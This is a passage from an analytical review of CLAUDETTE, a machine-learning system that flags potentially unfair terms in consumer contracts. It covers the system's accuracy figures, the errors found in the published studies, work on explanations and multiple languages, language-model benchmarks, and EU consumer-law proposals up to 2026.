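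Lippi and colleagues write in their conclusion that they could detect "over 80% clauses, with an 80% precision", but none of their systems quite reached both figures. The ensemble found 79.7% of unfair clauses with a precision of 82.6%, and the single SVM found 83.0% with a precision of 72.9%. The claim is a fair enough rounded summary of the main experiment, but a consumer organisation using the program on new contracts should expect results closer to 71% found at 78% precision.

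The annotators' kappa on these 10 contracts would correspond to an F1 of about 0.88. If that kappa refers to the same yes-or-no decision, the ensemble also performed well below a second human reader.

One possible reason the scores fell is that the new contracts lean more towards ordinary commerce. Jablonowska, Lagioia and colleagues (2021) later measured the effect of such a change directly in *Assessing the Cross-Market Generalization Capability of the CLAUDETTE System*. They assembled 142 contracts, labelled for nine kinds of clause, then trained a linear SVM on all market sectors but one and tested it on the one left out. F1 was 0.741 for health, 0.723 for games, 0.713 for finance and 0.675 for travel.

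The classifier missed some clauses because of unusual wording, such as a health app's right to "terminate the license", where the usual wording refers to terminating the contract. Sector rules caused other mistakes. The money-transfer company Transferwise told customers that they would bear the first 50 euros of certain unauthorised payments. EU payments law sets that cap, which protects the customer. The classifier flagged the sentence because it resembled clauses that limit a company's liability. It also flagged Expedia's warning that "airlines and other travel suppliers may change their prices without notice", which describes what other companies may do.

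A change of sector can explain only part of the ensemble's drop in performance, because the errors were different. In the cross-sector test, the SVM still found between 74% and 85% of the unfair clauses, and its main weakness was false alarms, with precision between 0.597 and 0.689. On the 10 new contracts, the ensemble mostly lost recall. Different labelling may have contributed, since the mistakes of early classifiers had influenced the labels of the 50 contracts but not those of the 10. Similar terms from sister companies may also have made the main test easier. With only 10 new contracts, one or two unusual ones could noticeably change the average.

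### Naming the kind of clause

To categorise the unfair sentences, Lippi and colleagues trained eight more SVMs, using only sentences that the lawyers had labelled unfair. Each SVM detects one kind of unfair clause, and a sentence can belong to several kinds. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported recall and the number of labels of each kind in the corpus.

| Kind of clause | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correctly named |
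|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | 1.000 | 0.941 | 0.970 | 64 of 68 |
| Contract by using | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 112 of 117 |
| Choice of law | 0.984 | 0.886 | 0.932 | 62 of 70 |
| Limitation of liability | 0.961 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 268 of 296 |
| Unilateral termination | 0.786 | 0.932 | 0.853 | 220 of 236 |
| Unilateral change | 0.832 | 0.814 | 0.823 | 153 of 188 |
| Content removal | 0.713 | 0.780 | 0.745 | 92 of 118 |
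| Arbitration | 0.832 | 0.814 | 0.823 | No whole number fits |

The rows for arbitration and unilateral change are identical, and the arbitration row is almost certainly a copying error. With 44 arbitration clauses, 35 correct answers would give a recall of 0.795 and 36 would give 0.818, so the reported recall of 0.814 is impossible. For unilateral change, 153 correct answers out of 188 would give 0.814. The preprint contains the same repeated row. How well the program recognises arbitration clauses therefore remains unknown.

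For most of the other categories, identifying an unfair clause's category is easier than detecting that the clause is unfair. Clauses on courts and governing law, for example, have distinctive vocabulary. Content removal clauses are harder to categorize, probably because companies use much the same words, and sometimes the same sentence, to claim the power to delete a user's content and the power to close the account.

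These scores apply only to sentences already identified as unfair. In practice the detector has to find those sentences first, and it misses some. The ensemble detected 72.7% of arbitration clauses (32 of 44) and 89.7% of jurisdiction clauses (61 of 68), with the other kinds in between. If it finds about 80% of content removal clauses and the second program recognises 78% of those, together they would flag and correctly name about 62% of all content removal clauses.

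### Third parties, damages and content

Lippi and colleagues also examined their system's errors. The phrase "third party" appeared in around 10% of the false alarms and around 10% of the missed clauses. They explain this by saying that the treatment of data collected by third parties may or may not be lawful, but neither of their examples is about data. In the false alarm, Spotify disclaims responsibility for other companies' applications. In the missed clause, Skype reserves the right to assign its terms to a third party without notice. None of the eight kinds of clause obviously covers such a transfer, so the training data must have contained few sentences like it.

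Sentences about responsibility for damages made up 14% of the false alarms but only 5% of the missed clauses, so the system flagged them too readily. In its terms, for example, Crowdtangle, a company that tracks social media posts, refused to pay for losses "resulting from your failure to comply with this obligation". The annotators did not count that as unfair, presumably because the loss would be the user's own fault. A program that counts words can't easily identify whose fault is meant, and the obligation itself is in an earlier sentence.

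Jablonowska and colleagues later found an even clearer false positive in the terms of the games company Supercell. Their classifier flagged as unfair a sentence confirming that nothing in the contract excludes liability for gross negligence, death or injury. The sentence uses nearly the same words as a clause that does exclude such liability.

More than 18% of the missed clauses concerned "content", such as its removal or who is responsible for its accuracy. Deliveroo's terms, for instance, explained that the company generally did not moderate its services, then mentioned in half a sentence that it might remove content that broke the terms. The percentages would be more informative if the paper also gave the share of all sentences that mention third parties, damages or content, since a common word will appear in many mistakes anyway. The group suggested adding hand-written rules to correct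 the classifier's output in these areas, which would require some of the manual work that machine learning had saved.

### The public web server

The group put a public version of CLAUDETTE online. A user pastes in a contract, and the program highlights the sentences it classifies as potentially unfair. Moving the cursor over a highlighted sentence shows the predicted clause type. In Lippi and colleagues' example, the program flags four of five sentences from Twitter's terms. Twitter's contract was part of the training corpus, so the example illustrates the display but does not test accuracy.

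The public server runs the eight combined SVMs instead of the full ensemble, which took too long. On the 50 contracts, the SVMs had an F1 of 0.781, slightly below the ensemble's 0.805. The group reported results on the 10 new contracts only for the ensemble, so there is no comparable figure for the public version.

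## Explanations, new languages, language models and the law, 2019 to 2026

CLAUDETTE's first public server showed users which sentences were suspect and what kind of clause each contained, but it didn't explain why it had flagged them. Lawyers at a consumer organisation can manage without explanations because they know the Directive, but a consumer may see nothing wrong with a clause on unilateral termination. Neither the lawyers nor the consumer can tell whether the program flagged the clause for a good reason or just because it contains "at any time".

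Part of the group tried to explain CLAUDETTE's results with rationales, sentences in which legal experts say why a type of clause may be unfair. *Deep Learning for Detecting and Explaining Unfairness in Consumer Contracts* (Lagioia, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot on liability clauses, for which two experts independently wrote 21 rationales. One expert preferred a few broad grounds, while the other preferred many narrow ones. The researchers hoped that rationales would also improve detection, since lawyers use such reasons both to find unfair clauses and to justify their findings.

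### How a memory network uses rationales

A memory network is a neural network with a store of texts that it compares with each input. Here the store holds the rationales. The full study, by Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and explaining unfairness in consumer contracts through memory networks*, used a simple version. The network turns the clause into a list of numbers, q, and each rationale into another, mᵢ. It then computes a similarity score s(q, mᵢ) for each rationale and converts it to a weight between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The weighted rationales add up to a single list:

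c = Σ wᵢmᵢ, where wᵢ = σ(s(q, mᵢ))

The network joins c to q and classifies the clause from the result. The rationales with high weights also serve as the explanation. Many memory networks use weights that must add up to 1, which would force this one to draw on some rationale even for a harmless sentence. It uses sigmoid weights instead, which are independent of each other, so a clause can match several rationales or none.

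Ruggeri and colleagues trained the network in two ways. Under weak supervision, it had the rationales but no information about which ones applied to which clause. Under strong supervision, the experts' choices were part of the training data, and the network incurred a penalty for each pair of a correct rationale m₊ and an incorrect one m₋:

max(0, 0.5 − σ(s(q, m₊)) + σ(s(q, m₋)))

If the correct rationale has a weight of 0.6 and the incorrect one 0.4, the gap is 0.3 short of the required margin of 0.5, so the penalty is 0.3. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.2, the gap exceeds the margin and the penalty is zero.

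The group doubled the corpus to 100 contracts, with 21,063 sentences, 2,346 of them potentially unfair. Four legal experts collected and analysed the contracts over 18 months. The study covered five of the original eight kinds and left out jurisdiction, choice of law and contract by using, which were easy to detect and almost always had the same rationale. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of clause and tested it by dividing the data into ten parts and holding out one at a time. The last four columns of the table give F1 scores.

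| Kind of clause | Clauses | Rationales | SVM | Convolutional network | Memory network, weak supervision | Memory network, strong supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 106 | 8 | 0.350 | 0.361 | 0.503 | 0.526 |
| Unilateral change | 344 | 7 | 0.673 | 0.654 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Content removal | 216 | 17 | 0.538 | 0.584 | 0.596 | 0.606 |
| Limitation of liability | 629 | 19 | 0.636 | 0.627 | 0.649 | 0.659 |
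| Unilateral termination | 420 | 28 | 0.636 | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.666 |

An LSTM scored lowest in every row. All the scores are well below the 2019 ensemble's 0.805, but the task was harder because each classifier had to find one kind of unfair clause among all the sentences in a contract, while the ensemble could flag any kind.

The memory network's advantage was small for three kinds of clause, and the SVM was slightly better for unilateral change. The largest gain was for arbitration, at 0.165 over the best baseline. That gain is also the least certain, because each test part contained only about 11 arbitration clauses.

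The rationales' contribution is also unclear. On termination clauses, the weakly supervised network scored 0.664 even though, by the researchers' own measure, it never used its memory. The strongly supervised network used its memory for nearly every termination clause and scored 0.666. The advantage over the SVM on these clauses must therefore come mostly from something else in the network.

### Whether the explanations were right

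Ruggeri and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if the network selected at least one of the rationales the experts had chosen for the clause. Their baseline rule always gave the most common rationale for that kind of clause. The table shows the share of all unfair clauses of each kind for which each method gave a correct rationale.

| Kind of clause | Memory network, strong supervision | Most common rationale every time |
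|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 50.0% | 69.8% |
| Unilateral change | 80.5% | 83.7% |
| Content removal | 9.3% | 54.6% |
| Limitation of liability | 14.5% | 67.6% |
| Unilateral termination | 63.1% | 38.8% |

The fixed rule does better than the network in four of the five rows. The network did badly on content removal and liability because it usually selected no rationale. When it did select one for a liability clause, it was right 83.5% of the time. The researchers stress this kind of figure in their discussion, but a user who wants to know why a clause is suspect also needs an explanation when the network selects no rationale.

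The network clearly succeeded only on termination clauses, where it selected almost four rationales per clause on average and so had more chances to include a correct one. The rationale with the highest weight was correct 38.7% of the time, no better than the fixed rule.

Some of the rationales are also weak explanations. One is that the provider may remove content to comply with a court order, and another is that it may close the account of a registered sex offender. Both describe what a clause permits, and a consumer who reads them will probably think the clause is sensible. The problem comes from the labelling guidelines, under which a termination or content removal clause counts as potentially unfair even if it lists good grounds.

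The study's introduction mentions an initial evaluation, with domain experts, of how well the rationales explain a flag, but the paper gives no results from it, so there is little basis for judging whether the explanations help anyone. The group nevertheless added explanations to the public server.

### Other markets, other languages and privacy policies

The group's cross-market test had shown that an SVM loses precision in a sector it was not trained on. *AI in search of unfairness in consumer contracts* (Lagioia, Jabłonowska and colleagues, 2022) later used the project's data to map the terms in different digital markets, for the same five kinds of clause as the memory network study. This use of the software is less demanding than warning a consumer, because a survey of a whole market can tolerate some errors in individual contracts, provided that the errors are not all in one sector.

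Language is a bigger obstacle in the European Union, which has 24 official languages. The multilingual corpus of 2021 contains 25 contracts, each in English, German, Italian and Polish. Labelling contracts by hand in every official language would require lawyers who can read each one. Galassi and colleagues compared hand labelling with three methods that reuse the English labels. The first copies the labels to the matching sentences of the foreign version. The second translates the English training contracts and keeps their labels. The third translates a new contract into English and runs the English classifier on it. They found that developers can often avoid labelling a new corpus without a significant loss of performance.

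That helps an agency in a small country, at least with the terms of international platforms. Contracts that local companies draft in their own language may be harder to check, because they don't have to follow the phrasing of an American original.

The group also adapted CLAUDETTE to privacy policies, and according to the CLAUDETTE website, a version of the software monitors changes to online platforms' policies daily. Ruggeri and colleagues note that judging a statement in a privacy policy requires information from elsewhere in the document. A policy can also break the law by leaving something out, which a program that only highlights suspect sentences cannot show.

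### Language models on the same corpus

The 50 contracts of 2019 are now a public benchmark. LexGLUE, a collection of legal tasks for testing language models, includes them under the name UNFAIR-ToS. The model has to identify which kinds of unfair clause, if any, each sentence contains. A simpler version of the data has only the labels "fair" and "unfair".

*Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) used the simpler version to compare fine-tuning with zero-shot prompting. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on large amounts of text and trains it further on labelled clauses. Zero-shot prompting gives a model written instructions but no labelled examples. The prompt listed the main kinds of unfair clause, and the models classified five clauses at a time. The table shows selected results. The share of unfair clauses in each test set is calculated from the reported scores.

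| Model | Approach | Unfair clauses in test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Fine-tuned | About half | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| BERT | Fine-tuned | About half | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| SaulLM-7B (trained on legal text) | Fine-tuned | About half | 0.736 | 0.975 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-7B | Fine-tuned | About half | 0.591 | 0.581 | 0.586 |
| o3-mini | Prompted | 11% | 0.427 | 0.913 | 0.582 |
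| o4-mini | Prompted | 11% | 0.354 | 0.903 | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 11% | 0.293 | 0.893 | 0.441 |

Given the figures Juttu and colleagues report, the fine-tuned and prompted models cannot have been tested on the same set, although the paper says they were. The dataset built for fine-tuning had equal numbers of fair and unfair clauses. But the prompted models' recall figures all correspond to whole numbers out of 103 unfair clauses, which is how many a tenth of the full, unbalanced corpus would contain.

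The difference matters a great deal because precision depends on how many fair sentences a program could flag by mistake. BERT wrongly flagged about 11% of the fair clauses and o3-mini about 15%. In a contract of 200 sentences, 22 of them unfair, each would find about 20 of the unfair ones, but BERT would also raise about 20 false alarms and o3-mini about 27. BERT's F1 would fall from 0.89 to roughly 0.64, not far above o3-mini's 0.58. At the rates it achieved on the 50 contracts, the 2019 ensemble would find 18 of the 22 with only three or four false alarms.

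This shows that the headline F1 of 0.89 is a poor guide to practical performance, though it does not prove that SVMs are better than BERT. A model trained on data in which half the clauses are unfair will flag too many clauses in a real contract, and training on the natural mix would probably raise its precision. Juttu and colleagues also ran BERT on 937 clauses from the web, without labels to check the results, and it flagged 188, or 20%. Its error rates would produce about that many flags if 11% of the clauses were unfair, and half of the flags would then be wrong.

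It is also unsafe to rank published scores together because studies split their data and average their results differently. The CLAUDETTE group held out whole contracts, whereas Juttu and colleagues divided up individual clauses, so sentences from one contract could appear in both training and test data. The type of average can also change a score considerably. If a program finds 90 of 100 liability clauses and 2 of 10 arbitration clauses, its recall is 84% when all the clauses are pooled and 55% when the recall for each kind is averaged. Juttu and colleagues cite an F1 above 0.92 on UNFAIR-ToS for Legal-BERT, another model trained on legal text, but we cannot compare this with 0.89 or 0.805 without knowing the split and the type of average.

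The corpus has also been public since 2018, so language models may have been trained on the test sentences and even the labels. The prompted models raised many false alarms, which suggests that they had not memorised many of the labels. Newer models may have, so a high score from one of them would be more convincing on contracts that lawyers had labelled recently and kept private.

OpenAI's prompted models in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025 and are several generations old by late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. A related study, *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026), used GPT-4.1, another older model, to sort passages from the terms of 31 large online services into the categories that platforms use to report content moderation. The model again found too many matches. One of the researchers, who had no formal legal training, checked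 60 passages that it had put in at least one category and agreed for only 37. Although the task was not to find unfair clauses, a consumer organisation that relied on a prompt alone would have to plan for the same tendency.

### The case for AI on the consumer's side

In *Consumer protection requires artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Lippi, Contissa, Torroni and four colleagues (2019) set out the political argument for tools like CLAUDETTE. They start from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's idea that the main defence against economic power is an opposing power. Consumer law already gives people many rights, but few have the time, knowledge or money to use them. Companies, meanwhile, use AI to profile customers and influence what they buy. Lippi and colleagues therefore argue that new laws are necessary but insufficient, and that consumers and their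 organisations need AI of their own. Spam filters and ad blockers are early examples.

*The Force Awakens* describes how consumers and authorities might use such tools. The meditation app Headspace let users opt out of its arbitration clause if they wrote to the company within 30 days, but this doesn't help users who haven't read the contract. An app on the user's phone could find the clause and offer to send the letter. It could also report potentially unfair clauses to the authorities, who might run their own programs to check every contract in use in their country. The paper acknowledges that a central platform collecting such information from consumers would itself create a privacy risk, and suggests technical safeguards.

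The authors accept that consumers already benefit from companies' AI, through free search engines, translation and useful recommendations, but they distinguish tools by who benefits. A personalised advertisement that leads someone to a book she enjoys benefits both her and the seller, while a program that warns her that an advertisement may be unfair benefits her but not the seller.

The argument rests on the claim that companies will not supply tools that work against sellers. This is weaker than the claim that consumers are worse off overall, which the distinction does not show. Lippi and colleagues say that private firms have too little incentive to develop such technology, and that even class actions or punitive damages would probably not make it profitable. They therefore call on governments, foundations and others to provide initial funding, and on lawyers and computer scientists to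 work together. They also urge researchers to cooperate with consumer organisations, which know the problems, often have the data, and would use the tools.

General-purpose language models have since weakened the claim about incentives. A company that sells an AI assistant earns money from it whether the user asks for a recipe or a contract review, and o3-mini detected 91% of the unfair clauses without special training. Companies have less reason to provide reliable labels, public tests of accuracy, and a way to refer flagged clauses to an authority that can act on them. The case for public funding is therefore stronger for these than for another detector.

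### The project and the law in late 2026

CLAUDETTE's website still offers a beta version of the public server, and the latest publication it lists is from 2024. The project's clearest tie to a consumer body is with BEUC, the European consumer organisation, which helped to fund the 2022 survey of digital markets and the earlier work on privacy policies. This funding does not show that BEUC has used the software to bring cases.

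On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published three proposals to change EU consumer protection law. The main one, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation and add rules on manipulative design, influencers and personalised advertising. The second would simplify existing consumer rules, and the third would reform cooperation between the authorities that enforce them. None of the three titles lists Directive 93/13/EEC among the laws to be amended or repealed, so its test of good faith and significant imbalance seems likely to remain.

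The proposals would change enforcement more. The Commission can now only coordinate national authorities in cross-border consumer cases. Under the proposals, it could investigate large cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, which is why it wants a regulation. The law on unfair terms would remain a directive, which takes effect through 27 sets of national rules. By that logic, the new powers would not cover the clauses CLAUDETTE detects, and national authorities, consumer organisations and courts would still have to deal with them.

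One detail of the proposal is relevant to the contract-by-using clauses in the corpus. It clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). This could help an authority act against a company that misleads users into staying after a change of terms, but it would not settle whether a clause that treats mere use as consent is unfair.

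The European Parliament and the Council have yet to discuss the package, so all of this may change. The Commission's stated aims for the Digital Fairness Act are to reduce harm to consumers, improve compliance and make rules more uniform. They do not include automated monitoring. In 2022, Lagioia, Jabłonowska and their co-authors complained that EU legislative debates paid too little attention to using technology to protect consumers. The Commission already maintains a database of successive versions of large platforms' terms, so an agency could run a detector on them without first collecting the contracts. Ranucci and colleagues retrieved 480 documents from this database in July 2026.
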